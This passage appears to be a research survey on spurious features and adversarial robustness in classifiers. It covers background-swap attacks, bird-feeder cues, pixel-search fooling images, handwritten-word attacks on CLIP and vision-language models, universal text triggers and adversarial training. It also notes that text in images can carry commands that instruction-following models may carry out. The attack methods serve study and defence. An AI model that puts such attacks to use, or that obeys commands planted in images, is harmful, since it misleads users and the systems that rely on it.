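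Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges, which could confuse a classifier whatever the background shows. Xiao's group therefore compared objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class with objects pasted onto backgrounds from a random class. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes fell from 89.9% with same-class backgrounds to 75.6% with random ones. The accuracy of one trained on all of ImageNet fell only from 82.3% to 76.3%. Neither ImageNet's larger number of images nor its finer classes explained much of the difference between the two drops.

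An attacker can do better by searching for an effective background than by picking one at random. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao's group found at least one background that made the network predict the background's class. The most effective insect background made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. Most insect backgrounds were much less effective, so the 87.5% figure depends on searching many candidates, and the best ones may have contained something more specific than typical insect surroundings. The attacker needs only the classifier's predictions to run this search. A person would notice the odd setting but still recognise the object.

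Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points and left the network close to chance when shown only backgrounds. This confirms that the correlation in the training data was largely responsible for the network's reliance on backgrounds. The training also lowered accuracy on unmodified images. Adversarial training did not eliminate the accuracy gap between images with matching backgrounds and those with random ones.

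### Images that trigger a class without its object

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, call a spurious feature harmful if it makes a classifier choose a class when no object of that class is present. Their main example is a bird feeder, which ImageNet classifiers label "hummingbird". A feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of one appears in another 15%. The feeder can also make a classifier choose "hummingbird" when the image shows a different animal, such as bees on the feeder.

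Neuhaus's group looked for such cues by splitting each class's score into a sum of components, each reflecting one way the training images of that class vary. For each main component, they started from a grey image and used gradient steps to raise that component. For example, if the resulting image showed a feeder and no bird, but the network still gave "hummingbird" high confidence, the component was a candidate spurious feature. They used an adversarially trained network because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise. One researcher checked all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, and after a second check the group kept 322 features in 233 classes.

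The group then found real photographs that showed only the cue, and four ImageNet classifiers gave these photographs the expected wrong label. The cue therefore works on networks that were not used in the search. An attacker who knows about the feeder can put one in the picture, and a person would see an ordinary scene. The four classifiers date from 2022 or earlier.

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, produced images with neither an object nor a visible cue. Their method starts with a black image and a chosen class. At each step it sets one colour value of a random pixel to a new random value, and keeps the change if the classifier's confidence in the chosen class rises. It needs the confidence scores but no gradients, and uses up to 50,000 queries per class. The table gives medians over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

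| Classifier | Confidence in the chosen class | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.9% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 99.6% | 3.62% |

The mean for ResNet-50 is lower, at 79.5%, so the attack was less effective for some classes. All three designs are years older than the attack. Gupta and colleagues also retrained each classifier with an extra class for fooling images, but with 150,000 queries the attack again reached median confidences of 97% or more. They retrained only the final layer, so a more thorough defence might work better.

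A few coloured dots on a black background do not resemble a photograph of any class, and the experiment does not connect them to a correlation in the training data, so they are better described as a blind spot than as a spurious feature. They also fall outside the narrow definition of an adversarial example, since a nearly black picture has no true class to preserve. Anyone who looked at one would know something was wrong, so the attack mainly threatens systems that nobody monitors.

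### Words written on objects

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from pictures paired with captions. To classify an image, it compares the image with a short text for each possible label and picks the closest match. Goh, Olah and colleagues found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) that many of CLIP's internal units respond both to a thing and to its written name. One unit responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs.

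Goh and colleagues tested an attack on CLIP by printing a word eight times, at fixed positions, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. "Trash" covered 7.6% of the pixels and made CLIP classify 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers. "Shark" made it classify 62.2% as "great white shark", and dollar signs made it classify 36.4% as "piggy bank". The researchers had searched for words that worked well, so an arbitrary word would probably do worse. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary for general readers, photographs of handwritten text often fool the model too, so an attacker needs only pen and paper.

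Written text in an image helps a classifier when it names the correct class. *Pixels still beat text* reports that CLIP classified 87.37% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly without any training on that dataset, and 100% once each image carried a handwritten sticker with the correct class. Reading text helps a model match pictures to captions, since the caption of a shop photograph may well repeat the shop's sign. The text becomes a spurious feature only when someone uses the model to name the object.

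In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested whether later models have the same weakness. They took 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside "taxi", and made a control version of each with the writing covered. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, the writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The table shows one of these 99 models and several larger models that answer questions about images.

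| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The newest of these models came out in 2025, so the figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. The forced choice also makes models unusually likely to choose the written word, because it is the only alternative to the correct answer.

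Both LLaVA models process images with the CLIP network in the first row, but the larger one resists attacks far better. This suggests that a stronger language model can compensate for the vision component's errors. The Llama result shows that size alone is not enough. In a preliminary test by Westerhoff's group, replacing LLaVA's vision component with a safer one did not clearly help.

Scores on the attacked photographs depend heavily on the training data. One network design scored anywhere from 68.4% to 91.8% when trained on ten different datasets. A network trained on the original version of one dataset scored 88.7%, while one trained on a version filtered by OpenAI's CLIP scored 71.2%. CLIP had selected images that it rated as a good match for their captions, which probably favoured images with the caption's words written in them. A spurious correlation can thus pass from one model to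 another when the first is used to choose the second's training data.

In later work, *Dyslexify* (2025) identifies the attention heads that carry information about written words in CLIP. Attention heads are small units that move information between parts of the image. Switching these heads off improved performance on attacked images by up to 22.06% and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by less than 1%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that a similar change to the vision components of several larger models substantially improved their answers under attack. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) applies the attack in the physical world, using printed stickers to target household robots.

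A person would easily see the note in any of these attacks, but would rarely mistake a clock for a taxi because of it. Besides suggesting a wrong label, text in an image can give a command, which a model that follows instructions may carry out, as *QuISE* (2026) describes.

### Artefacts in text datasets

In natural language inference, a classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Crowd workers wrote many of the hypotheses in the standard datasets. A quick way to contradict "A man is playing a guitar" is to write "Nobody is playing", so negative words became a sign of contradiction. Workers also tended to reuse the premise's words when writing entailed hypotheses. Researchers call such patterns annotation artefacts.

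Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, searched for short phrases that cause the same error on almost any input. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't nudge them the way one nudges pixels. Networks do, however, represent each word as a vector e. Wallace's group began with a filler phrase such as "the the the", computed the average gradient of the loss for the desired wrong label over a batch of texts, and replaced each word with the vocabulary word e′ that minimises:

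(e′ − e) · ∇L

This estimates how much the swap would change the loss. They kept the most promising candidates, measured their actual loss and repeated the process.

Putting "nobody" in front of the hypothesis cut accuracy on entailed sentences from about 90% to 0.5% or less on three models, including one that the search had not used. Some of these changes may have altered the true answer, since "nobody" can reverse a sentence's meaning. But "championship", which doesn't negate anything, also cut accuracy to below 1% on all three. Sentences that were contradictions were much harder to attack, with accuracy falling by an average of 8 to 19 points. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the triggers match known biases in the dataset.

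The link to a spurious feature is weaker in their test on film reviews. The phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, although the group had excluded opinion words. The phrase may exploit both faint associations in the training reviews and weaknesses of the particular model. A reader would notice it at once. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that looked natural to people and still worked. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also aims for natural-looking triggers, because simple checks can catch ungrammatical ones.

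### Checking whether a classifier uses an artefact

A pattern can be common in the data without influencing the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe an automated way to test for this:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that go with a particular label, and repeat the check on separate data.
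3. A further test keeps a pattern only if the classifier overuses the associated label on texts where the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. A language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct answer the same. A second language model checks the meaning, and the code confirms that the pattern has gone.
5. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls reliably, the pattern counts as one that the classifier uses.

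Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two language networks from 2018 and 2019, after training them on a large inference dataset called MNLI. The language model generated 625 candidate patterns, and the statistical stage selected ten. The table shows four of these. An odds ratio of 2.86 means the odds of the label are 2.86 times as high when the pattern is present.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change in probability after removal | Used by |
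|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always" or similar in the premise, "never" or similar in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | Neither |

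BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as proof that a strong correlation in the data need not affect a model. That conclusion is doubtful for this pattern, because its average effect is close to that of ordinary negation and it occurs in only about 1% of contradictions. The test may have had too few examples to give a reliable result.

Film reviews served as a control. The statistical stage found words such as "superb" and "terrible", but removing individual patterns of this kind while preserving the opinion barely changed BERT's prediction. When BERT classified toxic comments, however, removing references to race or ethnicity lowered its probability of "toxic" by roughly 45 to 50 points. Removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 66.8 points, but that pattern is hard to call spurious because insults are part of what makes a comment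 toxic.

In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, only 94 kept the correct answer, and rewrites often remove several overlapping patterns at once, so each figure is an upper limit on one pattern's effect. The method also cannot find cues that are hard to express as code, such as a writer's style.

*UNMASK* is an audit, but an attacker can use its patterns to decide what to add or remove. The changes read naturally, though a shift of 8 to 15 points will often leave the classifier's answer unchanged. A better attack uses a known cue, such as word overlap, to strongly favor the wrong answer. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" contains every word of "The judge thanked the lawyer" but does not follow from it. On HANS, a test set of such misleading pairs, BERT scored about 52% and RoBERTa about 74%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

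### Cost, transfer and visibility compared with gradient attacks

A gradient attack takes little computation for someone with access to the model. Fort, in *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime*, typically needed fewer than 100 gradient steps to fool CLIP. An attack with a written note requires neither gradient steps nor access to the model. The effort goes into finding a cue that the classifier uses. Neuhaus's group spent 13 hours on inspection to do this, and Wallace's group ran a gradient search. After that, anyone can use the cue on new inputs with almost no effort.

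Gradient attacks give an attacker more control than visible cues do. They can target nearly any class and, on an undefended network, succeed on almost every image. An attacker who relies on a visible cue can only target classes that have one, and the attack will fail on many inputs.

Visible cues tend to transfer between models trained on similar data, because the correlation is in the data. The same sticky notes fooled many separately built models, and "championship" also fooled a model that was not used in the search. Gradient perturbations transfer less consistently, because an attacker can design them to transfer or, as Nakkiran did, to affect a single network. But a visible cue becomes less effective when the training data change, as Westerhoff and colleagues found with the sticky notes.

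A feeder, a note or an extra word is visible to anyone who inspects the input closely, while small pixel changes can still escape notice. But a visible cue in an image does not depend on exact pixel values, so it can survive a change of camera or angle that might destroy a faint perturbation. Whether visibility matters depends on who is looking. A moderator would question "zoning tapping fiennes" in a review, but has little reason to question a bird feeder in a garden.

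## How adversarial training changes reliance on spurious features

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to ignore patterns that an attacker can reverse within the perturbation budget. A small perturbation leaves spurious cues such as a bird feeder or the lake behind a duck plainly visible, so the training gives the classifier little reason to stop using them. It can even make the classifier rely on them more, because it removes some of the faint core features that the classifier would otherwise have used instead.

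### Training against the worst permitted change

Adversarial training chooses the parameters θ to minimise the highest loss an attacker could cause within the budget, averaged over the training examples:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

*Auto-ART* credits Mądry's group with this min-max formulation. The designer chooses θ to make the loss small, and an imagined attacker chooses δ to make it large. In practice the two take turns, as *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes:

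1. Take a batch of training examples.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and perturb each input to raise its loss, usually with a few steps of PGD.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss on the perturbed inputs, with their original labels, and update the parameters to lower it.
4. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated network.

With three attack steps, each update takes four gradient computations instead of one. The attack in step 2 also only approximates the inner maximum. If it is too weak, the network may learn to mask its gradients instead of becoming robust. *Auto-ART* notes that this can happen under some settings of TRADES, a popular variant that splits the loss into a term for normal inputs and a term for attacked ones.

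Adversarial training keeps the original label on each perturbed input, on the assumption that no permitted change alters the true class. This assumption is safe for tiny perturbation budgets but fails for large ones.

### The best results in 2026 and their cost

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues measured 47% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The best figure on the RobustBench leaderboard is now 75.28%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results of 186 robust models and compared them with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model on each of the four tracks.

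| Benchmark and budget | Robust accuracy | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

All four use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a robust network after training. The leaderboard has no models from after 2024, so it may lag behind current research. The robust accuracies were measured with AutoAttack. RobustBench also accepts stronger attacks tailored to individual models, which could only lower these accuracies. Even the best CIFAR-10 model fails under attack on about a quarter of the images, and some successful attacks on adversarially trained networks are adversarial bugs.

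Part of the gap between the last two columns arises because the best ordinary models use different designs. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. A robust network will usually do worse than an ordinary one on pictures with unusual backgrounds because it is less accurate overall, so researchers testing for spurious features have to separate that effect from a greater reliance on backgrounds.

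### The adversarial loss of a linear model

Moayeri and colleagues first studied the question in a linear model, where they could calculate the effect of the attack exactly. The task is to predict a number Y from a list of normally distributed features X with covariance matrix Σ. The true relation is:

Y = θ_opt · X + W

W is random noise with standard deviation σ_w. The true weights θ_opt are zero for every spurious feature. A model that minimises the ordinary squared error therefore gives these features zero weight, however strongly they correlate with Y.

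Now suppose an attacker may change X by δ, within a budget ε, to raise the squared error. The average loss follows in three steps:

1. The change alters the prediction by θ · δ, which can reach ε‖θ‖_q. For an ℓ2 attacker, ‖θ‖_q is the Euclidean length of the weights. For an ℓ∞ attacker it is the sum of their absolute values, and for an ℓ1 attacker it is the largest absolute value.
2. The attacker always pushes the prediction further from the truth, so an error of size |e| grows to |e| + ε‖θ‖_q.
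3. The errors are normally distributed, so their average size is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times their standard deviation σ_θ. Squaring the result of step 2 and averaging it gives the loss.

L(θ) = σ_θ² + 2√(2/π) · σ_θ · ε‖θ‖_q + ε²‖θ‖_q²

The first term is the ordinary squared error, σ_θ² = (θ − θ_opt)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ_opt) + σ_w². The other two penalise large weights. One way to lower the total is to move some weight onto a spurious feature, which can reduce ‖θ‖_q while raising the ordinary error only slightly.

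### Two weights under two kinds of attack

This example has one core feature and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. Y equals the core feature plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and ε is 0.5. The table compares a model that uses only the core feature with one that uses both.

| Weights (core, spurious) | Ordinary error | Loss under ℓ2 attack | Loss under ℓ∞ attack |
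|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93, 0 | 0.015 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.6, 0.35 | 0.041 | 0.27 | 0.42 |

Without an attack, the two models make similar predictions, because the features are usually close to each other and the weights add up to 0.93 in the core-only model and 0.95 in the mixed model. Against the core-only model, the attacker uses the whole budget on the core feature and moves the prediction by 0.5 × 0.93 ≈ 0.47. Against the mixed model, an ℓ2 attacker has to split the budget, changing the core feature by 0.43 and the spurious one by 0.25, which moves the prediction by 0.35. The benefit of this smaller shift outweighs the mixed model's higher error without an attack.

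An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the full 0.5 without splitting the perturbation between them. This moves the mixed model's prediction by 0.475, slightly more than before. The mixed model therefore has a higher ordinary error without being more robust to this attack.

The weights (0.6, 0.35) are only an example. The ℓ2 loss reaches its minimum of about 0.26 near (0.7, 0.24), while the ℓ∞ loss is lowest at the core-only weights in the table. So ℓ2 adversarial training would give the spurious feature some weight, and ℓ∞ adversarial training would give it none.

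The extra robustness depends on the correlation. If the correlation falls from 0.9 to zero in later data, the mixed model's ordinary error rises from 0.041 to 0.29, while the core-only model's error stays at 0.015.

Increasing the spurious feature's scale can reverse the ℓ∞ result. If its values are three times as large, with the same correlation, a weight of only 0.117 gives the same contribution, and a change of 0.5 to the feature shifts the model's output by a third as much. The mixed model's ℓ∞ loss falls to 0.28, below the core-only model's 0.32. Image backgrounds can also be large-scale features. For example, water and land backgrounds might differ by 60 brightness levels when the attack budget is only 3. ℓ∞ training therefore doesn't automatically discourage the use of visible backgrounds.

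Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern with two core and three spurious features. As the attack budget grew, ℓ1 and ℓ2 training moved more weight onto the spurious features, whereas ℓ∞ training did so only after the researchers scaled those features up. With large ℓ1 budgets, the spurious features' share of the squared weights levelled off at 60%, their share of all five features. The damage an ℓ1 attack can do depends only on the largest weight, so training evens out the weights regardless of which features are core.

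The theory treats core and spurious features as separate parts of the input, which suits a background but not a colour that also covers the object. It describes the average over unlimited data, for a model that predicts a number rather than a class. Deep networks might behave differently, so the group also tested trained image classifiers.

### Tests on twenty adversarially trained networks

The tests covered twenty ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. Ten were trained against ℓ2 attacks with budgets from 0.25 to 5, and ten against ℓ∞ attacks with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Normally trained versions of both architectures served as baselines. The strongest ℓ2 training lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on normal images from 75.8% to 56.1%, so lower accuracy was a large confounder.

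Moayeri and colleagues used two kinds of distribution shift to test whether adversarial training does more than make networks less accurate in general. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar damage to the whole picture, which harms the object and the background alike. ObjectNet contains photographs that people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. If adversarial training only made networks less accurate in general, accuracy on both sets should fall by roughly the amount that the drop in ordinary accuracy predicts. This happened on ImageNet-C, but on ObjectNet the adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than predicted.

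This is consistent with a greater reliance on backgrounds, but ObjectNet also shows objects at unusual angles, such as an upturned chair, and difficulty with those angles could explain part of the extra drop in accuracy. ObjectNet is also a harder test, and accuracy on it might fall faster than ImageNet accuracy for any weak network. Networks trained without adversarial examples but with equally low ImageNet accuracy would have been a better control.

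Tests that replace only the background avoid the first problem. On ImageNet-9, the background gap is the drop in accuracy when random backgrounds replace same-class ones. As a share of accuracy with same-class backgrounds, the gap was 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9% for the ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks at ε = 5.

On Waterbirds, the researchers kept each network's internal layers fixed and trained a new final layer to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using data in which 95% of the birds appeared on their usual background. They then compared accuracy on usual and unusual backgrounds. The table shows how many adversarially trained networks had a larger gap between these two accuracies than the ordinary baseline.

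| Test | Trained against ℓ2 attacks | Trained against ℓ∞ attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 background gap | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds gap | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The linear model predicts this difference between the two norms. The difference also makes lower accuracy a less likely explanation, because each ℓ2 network had roughly the same ordinary accuracy as its ℓ∞ counterpart, so lower accuracy alone should have affected both groups about equally. In the Waterbirds experiment, only the final layer was trained on the new task. The result therefore shows that the networks' internal features make the background easy to use, but it does not show that adversarial training on Waterbirds itself would produce the same gap.

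A third kind of test adds noise to one region of a picture at a time. If noise on the object lowers accuracy much more than noise on the background, the network depends mainly on the object. On RIVAL10, a set with ten broad classes, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ adversarial training made networks depend relatively less on the object. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only ℓ2 training did so consistently. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with 1,000 classes, a smaller change can make one class's background resemble another's. Spurious features would then have a smaller scale, and ℓ∞ training would favour them less. This is a conjecture, because they did not measure the scale of those features.

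The ℓ2 results also held for a wider ResNet and, at a budget of 3, for five other designs. But some of the wider networks relied less on spurious features after ℓ∞ training than after ordinary training. The linear model can't explain this decrease, because in that model ordinary training already gives spurious features no weight. All the networks tested date from 2022 or earlier, and the group did not run the background tests on the larger networks that now lead the ImageNet track.

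### A colour cue that raises robust accuracy

If attacks worked mainly by exploiting spurious features, adding one to the data should make a classifier easier to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by tinting each CIFAR-10 image red or green, adding 0.25 to that colour channel on a scale from 0 to 1. They varied how often images from the first five classes were red and images from the other five were green. The ratio of these tints to the opposite ones ranged from 1:1, where the tint carries no information about the class, to 19:1, where it matches the image's half of the classes 95% of the time. They used standard training to fit a ResNet-18 to each version of the data, then attacked it on test images with the same correlation.

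A stronger correlation between tint and class raised accuracy on unattacked images, and it raised accuracy under attack by up to four times as much. An attacker with the common budget of 8/255 could remove only about an eighth of the tint, so the remaining tint still narrowed the answer to five classes. The researchers got a similar result with brightness instead of colour. They also retrained the adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-9 pictures with either matching or random backgrounds. Matching backgrounds usually improved accuracy under attack more than accuracy on unattacked images.

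This shows that spurious features do not always make a classifier easier to attack. The tint is spurious but robust, so it helps the classifier as long as the correlation holds and the attacker can make only small changes. An attacker who is allowed to recolour the whole picture can use the tint to fool the classifier. Robust accuracy on a standard test set does not reveal this weakness, because the test set has the same correlation as the training data and the small-change attack used in the test leaves the tint mostly intact.

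### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the reliance

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) studied a model in which adversarial training can also reduce the use of spurious features. The model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The core feature is normally distributed around μ₁ for one class and −μ₁ for the other. The spurious feature is centred on μ₂ or −μ₂ and matches the correct class in a fraction ζ of the examples. A feature's separability is its squared mean divided by its variance, and more separable features are easier to learn.

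The classes overlap on the core feature, so even ordinary training gives some weight to the spurious feature, which provides extra evidence about the class.

Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes with every update. Wang and colleagues replace it with a two-stage proxy:

1. Find the most accurate linear classifier for the normal training data.
2. Perturb every training example once, in the direction that most damages this classifier.
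3. Find the most accurate linear classifier for the perturbed data.
4. Compare the two classifiers on normal test data in which the spurious feature is right only half the time.

A hypothetical calculation with this procedure shows how the outcome depends on the data. Both features have variance 1. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.1, and the ℓ2 budget is √2 times as large, the adjustment Wang and colleagues use to make the two budgets comparable. The last three columns give the weight on the spurious feature divided by the weight on the core feature.

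| Spurious feature right | Means (core, spurious) | Normal data | After ℓ2 perturbation | After ℓ∞ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1, 1 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 2, 1 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 1, 1 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 95% | 1, 2 | 0.89 | 1.27 | 1.26 |

The ℓ2 perturbation increases relative reliance on the spurious feature in every row. It changes each feature in proportion to that feature's weight in the first classifier, and the core feature always has the larger weight here, so it is changed the most. This is close to what happens in the model of Moayeri and colleagues.

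The ℓ∞ perturbation weakens both features by the same amount, so the weaker one loses a larger share of its signal. In the first row, the spurious feature's average agreement with the label is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the perturbation lowers it to 0.3, a loss of a quarter. The core feature falls from 1 to 0.9, a loss of only a tenth. When the spurious feature matches the label in 95% of examples, its average agreement is 0.9, so it loses only a ninth and the advantage disappears. A more separable core feature restores the advantage (second row), while a more separable spurious feature makes the problem much worse (last row).

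Wang and colleagues tested a wide range of means with a perturbation budget of 0.01 and found that ℓ∞ perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced test data when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was severe, the perturbations helped only if the core feature was easier to separate. Experiments on artificial data with two features gave similar results, both for the two-stage procedure and for standard adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbation at every step. ℓ2 perturbations also led to improvements in a few isolated settings, which the researchers attribute to noise.

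In both papers, ℓ2 training tends to increase reliance on spurious features, and the effect of ℓ∞ training depends on how strong the spurious feature is relative to the core one. The papers differ mainly in the classifier they start from. The first assumes that ordinary training ignores spurious features, so adversarial training can only leave reliance at zero or raise it. The second starts with a classifier that already uses them, as real image classifiers do, so reliance can also fall. That might explain why the wider ResNets relied less on spurious features after ℓ∞ training, but Wang and colleagues did not test image data, where nobody has a good way to measure separability.

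A feature's separability is different from its resistance to attack. Multiplying a feature by ten makes it harder for an attacker to disturb but leaves its separability unchanged. With both variances fixed at 1, separability and resistance rise together, so these calculations can't show which matters more.

### Changes that should alter the answer but don't

Adversarial training makes a classifier's answer harder to change, which can cause errors when a change to the input also changes its true class. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call such failures invariance-based adversarial examples. In a standard adversarial example, the classifier's answer changes although the true class stays the same.

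Ordinary training can also leave a classifier insensitive to changes that alter an input's true class, and a spurious cue makes this worse. Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the digit. A ResNet trained on these images made no errors on them, but misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel. In a second version, each digit had its own type of background texture. The network again made no training errors, but misclassified 87.8% of test images when the textures no longer matched the digits. Because the cue always identified the digit in training, the network learned little about the digits' shapes, so changing the digit while keeping the cue would often have left its answer unchanged.

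Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, then connected the problem to defences against small perturbations. A simple defence for MNIST turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and all others black. Most pixels are already nearly black or nearly white, so an ℓ∞ attacker needs a budget of almost 0.5 to affect the result. But someone can draw grey strokes with brightness 0.49 that make a 1 look like a 4 to any human reader. The defence erases the strokes, so the classifier still labels the image "1".

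Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain why no single perturbation budget avoids both excessive invariance and excessive sensitivity. Each image has a smallest change, of size ε*, that alters its true class. A classifier trained to be robust to changes larger than ε* must keep the original label for some images that now belong to another class. If it is trained only for changes smaller than ε*, larger changes that preserve the true class may still fool it. A distance measure that always ranked class-preserving changes as smaller than class-changing ones would solve this, but the paper proves that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

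To create invariance-based examples, Tramèr and colleagues took a test image and searched the training set for a similar-looking image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then moved the test image as far towards this match as the budget allowed. Forty people labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. The attack succeeded on 21 of 100 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and 37 of 100 at 0.4. One of the researchers also edited images by hand and succeeded with 88% of them at 0.4.

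The table covers images from the automated attack that most of the people said had changed class. It shows how often classifiers gave the new, correct answer on these images.

| Classifier | Budget 0.3 | Budget 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 33% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS, a defence that works on black-and-white images | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | 0% | 16% |

All three networks agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. The ordinary network also made many mistakes on the altered ones, so robust training worsens an existing weakness. The percentages come from a few dozen images at most. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the training budget rose. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones.

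The clearest case is a defence whose classifier was proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, as intended, but matched the human labels on only 63%. On the handmade examples, it matched them on 12%, about what guessing would achieve. The proof is correct, but it guarantees a constant answer even for changes that alter the right answer.

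### Features that are too robust

A classifier can be this stable and still score well on the normal test set only if the data contain a predictive feature that survives very large perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust and use a small model to show how they arise. The core feature, which alone determines the class, is +0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other. A second feature is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in general. But the dataset's creators leave out unusual inputs, and in the remaining data the second feature nearly always matches the class.

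With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99, an attacker can reverse the core feature but not the second one. A classifier that uses only the second feature is therefore almost perfectly robust on this dataset, but it also ignores a change to the core feature that changes the input's true class. The second feature is spurious because it correlates with the label only as a result of how people collected the data. Robust training favours it for the same reason it can favour the water behind a bird. A possible real example is the number of bright pixels in a digit, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST but presumably not in handwriting generally.

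Training a classifier to ignore changes that don't matter helps somewhat. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who could also rotate and shift the digits slightly. Those networks' labels matched people's labels more often on the altered digits, and training networks for large perturbation budgets became harder. Still, networks trained this way at large budgets did worse than an undefended one.

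MNIST budgets of 0.3 or 0.4 are about ten times the 8/255 common for colour photographs, so the same numbers can't be expected on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but class-changing perturbations exist there too. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. They also note that some CIFAR-10 defences aim for robustness at 32/255, which is large enough for a perturbation to turn one class into another. Under an ℓ2 budget, covering a small object takes only a small change. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of length 19, while random noise of the same length was imperceptible.

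In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether stronger robust classifiers draw the boundaries between classes where people do. They used an image generator to search for pictures that one robust ImageNet classifier would put in one class and a second in another, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 such pictures with four classifiers, all trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and had 60 people choose between the two classes for each picture they saw.

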